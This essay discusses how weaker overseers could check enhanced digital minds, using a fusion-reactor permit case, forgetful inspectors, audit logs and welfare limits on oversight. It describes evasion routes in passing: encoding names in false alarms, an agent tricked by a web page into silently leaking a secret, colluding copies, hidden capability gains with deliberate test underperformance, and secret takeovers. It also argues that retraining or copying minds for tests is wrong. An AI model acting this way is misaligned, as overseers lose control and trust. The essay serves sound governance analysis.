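The enhanced may think, trade and argue as they please. But they need a permit for any project that could kill many people, give somebody control of the city's computers, or do damage that nobody can undo. The city handles applications under four rules:

1. The applicant has to show that the project is safe. Officials don't have to show that it is dangerous.
2. The court refuses any part of a project that it can't check.
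3. The city pays rival enhanced persons a fee to look for faults and a prize for each real one.
4. Citizens chosen by lot can halt the project at any time, and they don't have to win an argument with the applicant first.

Drug companies already have to show that their products are safe, and the officials who judge the trials needn't be able to invent a drug. The harder problem is deciding which projects need a permit. A list of dangerous inventions would be out of date as soon as an enhanced person thought of a new one. The city does better to set limits on quantities that an inspector can measure, such as the energy a project stores and the computing power it uses, and to require a permit for any project that exceeds one. But this rule requires permits for many harmless projects, and it misses any dangerous project that stays below all the limits.

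### A new kind of reactor

Vera, an enhanced engineer, thinks a hundred times faster than a biological human and knows more physics than the rest of the city put together. She applies to run a new kind of fusion reactor that would supply 1,000 megawatts.

Vera can prove some of her claims. The city's engineers specify that the control program must cut off the fuel within ten milliseconds if any two of the five temperature sensors read above a fixed limit. Vera writes the program and a proof that it meets this specification, and a small proof checker accepts the proof. She also proves that her simulation of the heat flow ran correctly on the equations she published, but neither proof shows that the equations describe the real machine.

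Vera's best safety argument needs so little physics that any juror can follow it. The reactor holds one gram of fuel at a time, and if all of it fused at once, it would release about as much energy as 80 tonnes of TNT. The city can therefore build the reactor ten kilometres from the nearest home. But the argument assumes that ordinary fusion is the only reaction the machine can set off, and an overseer should doubt that assumption in a new kind of reactor. If the machine could turn the whole gram into energy, the explosion would equal more than 20,000 tonnes of TNT. Vera can't prove that this is impossible in her machine, so she has to defend the assumption against her rivals.

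None of the rivals can fault it, but they object to other parts of the design. Oskar points out that all five sensors share one power supply, so a single failure would disable them all. The specification didn't mention power supplies and no juror had thought of them, but anyone can confirm the fault by unplugging the supply. Vera adds separate supplies.

Lin says that radiation will make the reactor's wall brittle within ten years, while Vera says it will last thirty. They argue until they trace their disagreement to how much one alloy weakens after a given dose. The court orders samples irradiated in an existing reactor, and a technician bends them until they break.

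The last objection is that the hot fuel might cause a violent accident about once in 10,000 years. The argument for this and Vera's reply each run to 400 pages. Neither side can find the step where the other goes wrong, and neither can the jury. The court lets Vera run a reactor a hundredth of the size for two years, without trying to guess who is cleverer, because even the accident her rival describes would do little harm at that size. Two years without an accident are almost no evidence about an event that rare, but they do show whether the fuel behaves as her equations predict.

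The court refuses one part of the plan outright. Vera wanted a controller that would rewrite itself as it learned, raising the output to 1,300 megawatts. She can prove that every new version will obey the temperature rule, but the extra power comes from running the fuel in conditions where only she can tell whether that rule is enough.

### What the refusal costs

Suppose Vera was right and her controller was safe. The city then loses 300 megawatts for as long as the reactor runs. If a biological human needs 5 kilowatts in total, that power would have supported 60,000 people. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. At that rate, 300 megawatts would support 7.2 million digital minds.

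The trial also delays the other 1,000 megawatts by two years, which is 2,000 years to a citizen who thinks a thousand times faster than a human. Nobody runs a refused controller, so nobody finds out when refusing it was a mistake. Officials would get the blame for an explosion but not for a needless refusal, so they will probably refuse too often.

Vera also has to show her design to competitors who could copy it. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, illustrate this problem with John Harrison, the clockmaker who worked out how sailors could find their longitude and then waited forty years for his reward. They propose having software agents examine the invention and bargain over it inside sealed hardware, which deletes everything if they don't reach a deal. The city could have Vera's rivals examine her design in the same way.

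The seal is only as good as the companies that make the hardware. Suppose k companies have to collude to break it, each has an independent chance p of giving the plot away, and each pays a penalty C if anybody does. In Stephenson and colleagues' model, colluding doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth at most

C × k × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k.

With three companies and a 20% chance each, the seal protects a secret worth up to 2.9 times the penalty, and with five companies, about ten times. That may be enough for a reactor design, but not for a secret that would give its owner control of the city.

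### An inspector that forgets

Permits cover only projects that people declare. To find the others, somebody has to look inside private computers, which may contain a digital person's home, diary and thoughts. Bostrom and Shulman give another reason to look, which is that someone could create digital persons inside a private computer, then imprison and abuse them without outsiders knowing. A sufficiently advanced mind could even do this within its own thoughts, which they call "mind crime".

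They suggest a digital inspector with public code and full access to the computer. It would report whether a crime is taking place and then discard its memories of the inspection. Unlike a human detective, it wouldn't remember private material, such as love letters, after a search that found nothing illegal.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described an earlier version for treaties between rival states. Each state would contribute members to a joint inspection team, and every member could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be public and too short to hide a code. The states would also regularly reset the team to a saved copy, so that nobody could use what the team had learned to plan an attack.

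It's hard to be sure that an inspector has forgotten. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, point out that humans can't prove they have forgotten something, and that a program might have a hidden copy of its memories. Sealed hardware can prevent this, but researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by measuring its timing or memory use, and in this city the people under inspection are the ones best able to do that.

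Even if the inspector answers only "crime" or "no crime", 30 answers are enough to single out one person among a billion, so someone who had corrupted it could encode a name in a pattern of false alarms. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial remedy, a system that keeps a user's data inside sealed hardware and lets nothing out until a log has recorded its exact contents, its recipient and the reason for sending it. The user can read the log and can tell if the operator deletes an entry or shows them a different log.

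In one demonstration, a malicious web page tricked an AI agent into sending out a secret. The agent didn't mention this in its answer to the user, but the log recorded it. Logging added only 0.44% to the time agents took on a set of everyday tasks. However, logging exposes leaks but doesn't prevent them, and the operator could still send messages in a code that the user can't read. Shiina and colleagues assume that the operator won't risk leaving such evidence. The city would also have to delay showing the log to suspects, because it would warn the guilty ones.

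Forgetting can also hurt innocent people, because if the inspector accuses somebody and then forgets why, the accused has nothing to challenge. It would be better to erase everything after a clean inspection but keep a sealed record after an accusation. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* lists appeals, software updates and incident handling among the challenges for private safety checks on AI services.

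AI companies are already trying something similar. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for misuse across a business customer's related conversations. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert, and the customer decides whether to share more. Anthropic instead keeps business customers' data for 30 days if they use its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). This gives customers less privacy but lets investigators examine a case without a suspect's cooperation.

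Full access helps the city most when the crime is easy to recognise. An inspector could probably recognise the torture of a humanlike mind, but an enhanced person's plan might rely on ideas the inspector has never encountered.

### Who defines a lawful thought?

Zero-knowledge proofs would be more private, but somebody first has to write the rule as an exact computation, as *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) points out in discussing their use in business regulation. *INTCC* (2026) describes a system for proving that a recorded data-processing session followed an agreed policy, but the proof doesn't cover intentions that nobody wrote down. Under the scheme in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), human auditors still have to decide whether the proven facts satisfy the law.

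A zero-knowledge proof can check a mind without revealing its thoughts, but it needs an exact rule, whereas an inspector who sees everything can apply a vague one. An exact rule against murderous thoughts would be hard to write, because novelists, detectives and angry people who would never kill anyone also plan murders. If ordinary legislators wrote the rule, the enhanced would find murderous thoughts that it allowed. If the enhanced wrote it, they could leave gaps for themselves. If the overseers wrote it, they could make it forbid plans to vote the overseers out.

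A bad definition would also do more damage than an ordinary bad law, because automatic proofs could enforce it in every mind at every moment, whereas police can't be everywhere and many officers ignore the silliest cases. The city should therefore demand proofs only about the resources a mind uses and what it sends out, such as how many copies it runs and what commands it gives the reactor. For mind crime, a court could send in the inspector when it has evidence against a particular person.

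This would leave some wrongs unpunished. Bostrom and Shulman imagine an AI that can work out someone's private thoughts from their public behaviour, and so violates their privacy merely by thinking. An enhanced person could do the same, and the city has no good way to stop it.

### Oversight methods that wrong a person

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) tell the story of Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make her safe, the company secretly tests her in virtual worlds and sometimes lets her believe that she has escaped. When she chooses badly, the company erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. One stage lasts ten million years for Emma but just under two years for the company.

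All these methods have counterparts in AI safety. Bradley and Saad argue that the company plausibly wrongs Emma in ten ways: by creating her for such a purpose, destroying copies of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her, exploiting her, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her political rights. According to *AI Welfare*, a review of recent research, Long, Sebo and Sims (2025) find a similar conflict throughout the standard safety methods.

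Bradley and Saad argue that the company can't justify destroying Emma as self-defence. They say she poses no immediate threat, so destroying her is like assassinating innocent scientists because they could misuse their abilities. The company also created the danger itself.

Vera's position is different, because she asked for her enhancement. A city could reasonably attach conditions to a licence to enhance, just as it makes pilots take medical tests that passengers don't need. Some conditions seem fair and others don't:

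| Method | What it does to a person | Could a licence require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing them down | Removes part of the enhancement | Yes |
| Halting them | Takes time out of their life | Yes, if it is brief and the city guarantees to restart them |
| Secret testing | Deceives them | Only for unannounced tests of their work, agreed in advance |
| Reading their thoughts | Ends their privacy | Only with a court's permission, on specific evidence |
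| Copying them for tests | Creates another person in custody | No |
| Replaying a saved state | Makes a person live through the event again | No |
| Retraining | Changes what they value | No, though they could choose it freely |

Consent can't justify everything. Bostrom and Shulman warn that somebody could engineer a mind to consent, or that an unusually compliant person could make enough copies to form an exploited underclass. Even without such abuse, a copy's consent is in doubt, since a copy of Vera remembers signing the licence but never signed it. The city could ask each copy to sign when it wakes, and let any copy that refuses live without the enhancement.

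Respecting these limits makes the overseers weaker. AISI learned much of what it knows about Claude Mythos 5's attack by replaying the incident many times with different evidence. Investigators couldn't do that to Vera. They would have to rely on records and witnesses, as they do with human suspects, even though she is far better than a human at planning around such evidence.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest a safeguard that only digital minds could use. Before altering their own mind, a digital person saves a copy of themselves, which later examines the effects and can approve or veto the change. The copy is less capable than the enhanced version but knows better than anyone what that person used to care about. However, the enhanced version would know best how to persuade it. The copy is also a person, so it needs to agree to the job and have a life afterwards.

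### How the city could fail

Vera might persuade the jurors without proving her case. In the debate experiments, rhetorical tricks shifted people's verdicts by several percentage points, and a far cleverer speaker might shift them much more. To limit this, the court can require written arguments and have a neutral translator restate them. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest "guardian AIs" that stand between people and extremely persuasive systems. But an enhanced person could bypass the jury by persuading voters to abolish it. The city could require two votes a year apart, but a mind running at a thousand times human speed would have the equivalent of a thousand years to prepare its second campaign.

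Speed matters far less in court than in an emergency. A one-day hearing lasts almost three years for an enhanced digital person, but her equally fast rivals have just as long to answer her. In an emergency, no human could react in time. The city can partly avoid this problem by making machines stop by default. Vera's reactor could receive one day's fuel at a time, and only if seven of twelve citizens approve. If the twelve are asleep, confused or dead, the reactor stops. This works only for machines that are safe to switch off, and it also lets six corrupt citizens withhold approval to demand a bribe.

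An alliance among the enhanced would be worse. The city relies on rivals to expose each other, but some of those rivals might be copies of one person. Shulman argues that economic competition would favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will accept deletion to further the group's aims. Ordinary penalties wouldn't deter them. In his example, a state attacks first and destroys its enemy, but retaliation kills 90% of its own people. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary individuals, but a superorganism could replace the dead with copies.

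The city can forbid people from reviewing the work of their own copies, and it can limit the share of computing power that any group of copies uses. In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley proposes that all copies of one person share a single vote, so that nobody could win an election by making copies of themselves. These rules would not stop unrelated enhanced persons from agreeing to review each other's projects leniently. The city could invite reviewers from other cities, who would have less to gain from such a deal.

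The worst case is a single irreversible act that someone carries out without applying for permission. Vera's application gave the court, her rivals and the public time to look for faults, but they would have no such time if someone secretly designed a virus or a takeover of the city's computers. The city would then depend on its measurements of energy and computing power, on inspections, and on somebody noticing something strange. If the plan needed few resources and looked like ordinary work until the last moment, the city would probably fail to stop it.

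### Why the stronger would go on obeying

Enhanced digital persons may obey their overseers only while they have to. In *The Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal by nature, because even "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest" by secret plot or alliance. He thought they were even more equal in mind than in body. In his view, this equality makes life without a government dangerous for everyone, so even the strongest have a reason to accept one.

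Enhancement ends the equality of minds, but Hobbes's argument depends mainly on everyone being vulnerable. A brilliant mind is still vulnerable if other people control the electricity and cooling its computers need. In a related comment below his essay, Dearnaley argues that a high-tech society has to treat its members fairly equally because even a few disaffected people with technical skills could do massive damage.

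So the city has to make sure nobody escapes this dependence. It should ask whether Vera's reactor could explode, and also who would control its power. If the electricity goes to the public grid, the citizens can still cut her off. But even a safe reactor could make her ungovernable if she uses it to run her own computers behind walls that only she can open.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would place no limits on us and they could have no property. If the enhanced no longer needed anything from ordinary citizens, those citizens would be in the same position as Hume's creatures, with their safety dependent on the kindness of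 the enhanced.

The enhanced may keep the court partly out of kindness, since an uploaded person can have parents, friends and a conscience. But they also have a selfish reason to keep it, because they need protection from each other. A court that none of them controls could suit them all, much as rival companies accept a judge who knows less about their business than they do. Even the leader might want a rule that protects the weaker party, since the leader may later fall behind.

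These reasons no longer apply if one person gets so far ahead that no rival could catch up or fight back. The court would also have no one able to check that person's work. The overseers can be much weaker than Vera, but the city needs other people who are at least close to Vera's level.

### Comparing the three policies

A city could instead cap everyone's intelligence, or follow Dearnaley and keep its overseers ahead of every citizen.

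| | Cap everyone | Keep overseers ahead | Let weaker overseers check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Good while inspectors can find every large computer, but one successful cheat may have no equal | Best if the overseer is trustworthy, catastrophic if it isn't | Good for declared projects and exact rules, poor against secret plans |
| Liberty | Nobody can enhance beyond the limit | Citizens can enhance, but live under a mind that may understand everything they do | Citizens can enhance and think freely, but need permission for large projects |
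| Forgone benefit | Largest, because nobody develops the most advanced ideas | Smallest, because the overseer can approve ideas that others can't follow | In between, because the court refuses good ideas that it can't check |
| Abuse by overseers | Citizens can understand what the overseers do, though not always stop it | Citizens may be unable to detect it or stop it | Overseers can obstruct projects and take bribes, but rivals can expose them |

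Dearnaley's policy works best on the problems that the checking city handles worst. A leading overseer might recognise a secret plan from a few odd purchases, react in time and see through a persuasive lie. It could also have approved Vera's controller, saving the city 300 megawatts. If people could be confident of building an overseer with no ambitions of its own, they would have good reason to prefer it to a jury and many paid rivals.

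He is also partly right about intelligence, since the city gives its cleverest minds no power but can't do without their help.

But a mistake about the leading overseer could be permanent. Shulman points out that a government could staff its police, army and bureaucracy with billions of copies of one saved mind, replacing each copy after a short time so that its values never drift. Such a force could protect either a liberal constitution or a tyranny indefinitely. Bostrom and Shulman therefore want several groups in society to share control of any AI security force. Corrupt members of Vera's jury could also do serious harm, but the city could replace them the following week.

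A cap avoids these dangers only while everyone obeys it. If someone breaks it, there may be no one able to understand what they are doing, because every law-abiding citizen has stayed below the limit. The checking city has a thousand people who might be able to understand.

### Mixed policies

A city could let people enhance themselves in steps, for example by doubling their speed at most once a year, as long as rivals at the current level can still find faults in each other's work and jurors can still confirm them. After ten years, a person could think 1,024 times as fast as at the start. The most impatient citizens would wait ten years for a speed they could have had at once without the limit, but nobody could leap far ahead of the rest. The city would also have time to notice if its methods stopped working. Bradley and Saad count such gradual limits among the wrongs done to Emma, but the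 limits seem easier to justify for people who are asking for more than human ability.

Steps measured in speed are easy to enforce. Steps in reasoning ability are harder to enforce, because a change to a mind might make it much better at reasoning without using more computing power. Someone who found such a change could hide it and deliberately do badly in tests.

A city could also build a few advisers that are more capable than any citizen but have no authority. They would own nothing and run on isolated computers, and their only job would be to find faults and explain them in ways ordinary people can test. This would give the city much of the intelligence that Dearnaley wants from a leading overseer while leaving the power to halt with the jury. The advisers would be less likely to share a blind spot or a plan if different organisations built them by different methods.

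But the jury might come to accept whatever the advisers recommended, which would give the advisers authority in practice. To prevent this, the court would have to treat them as it treats Vera's rivals, using their objections only once somebody has confirmed them. An adviser could then alert the court to a danger that every rival had missed. But if an adviser assured the court that Vera's self-rewriting controller was safe, without an argument the jurors could check, the court would still have to refuse the controller.
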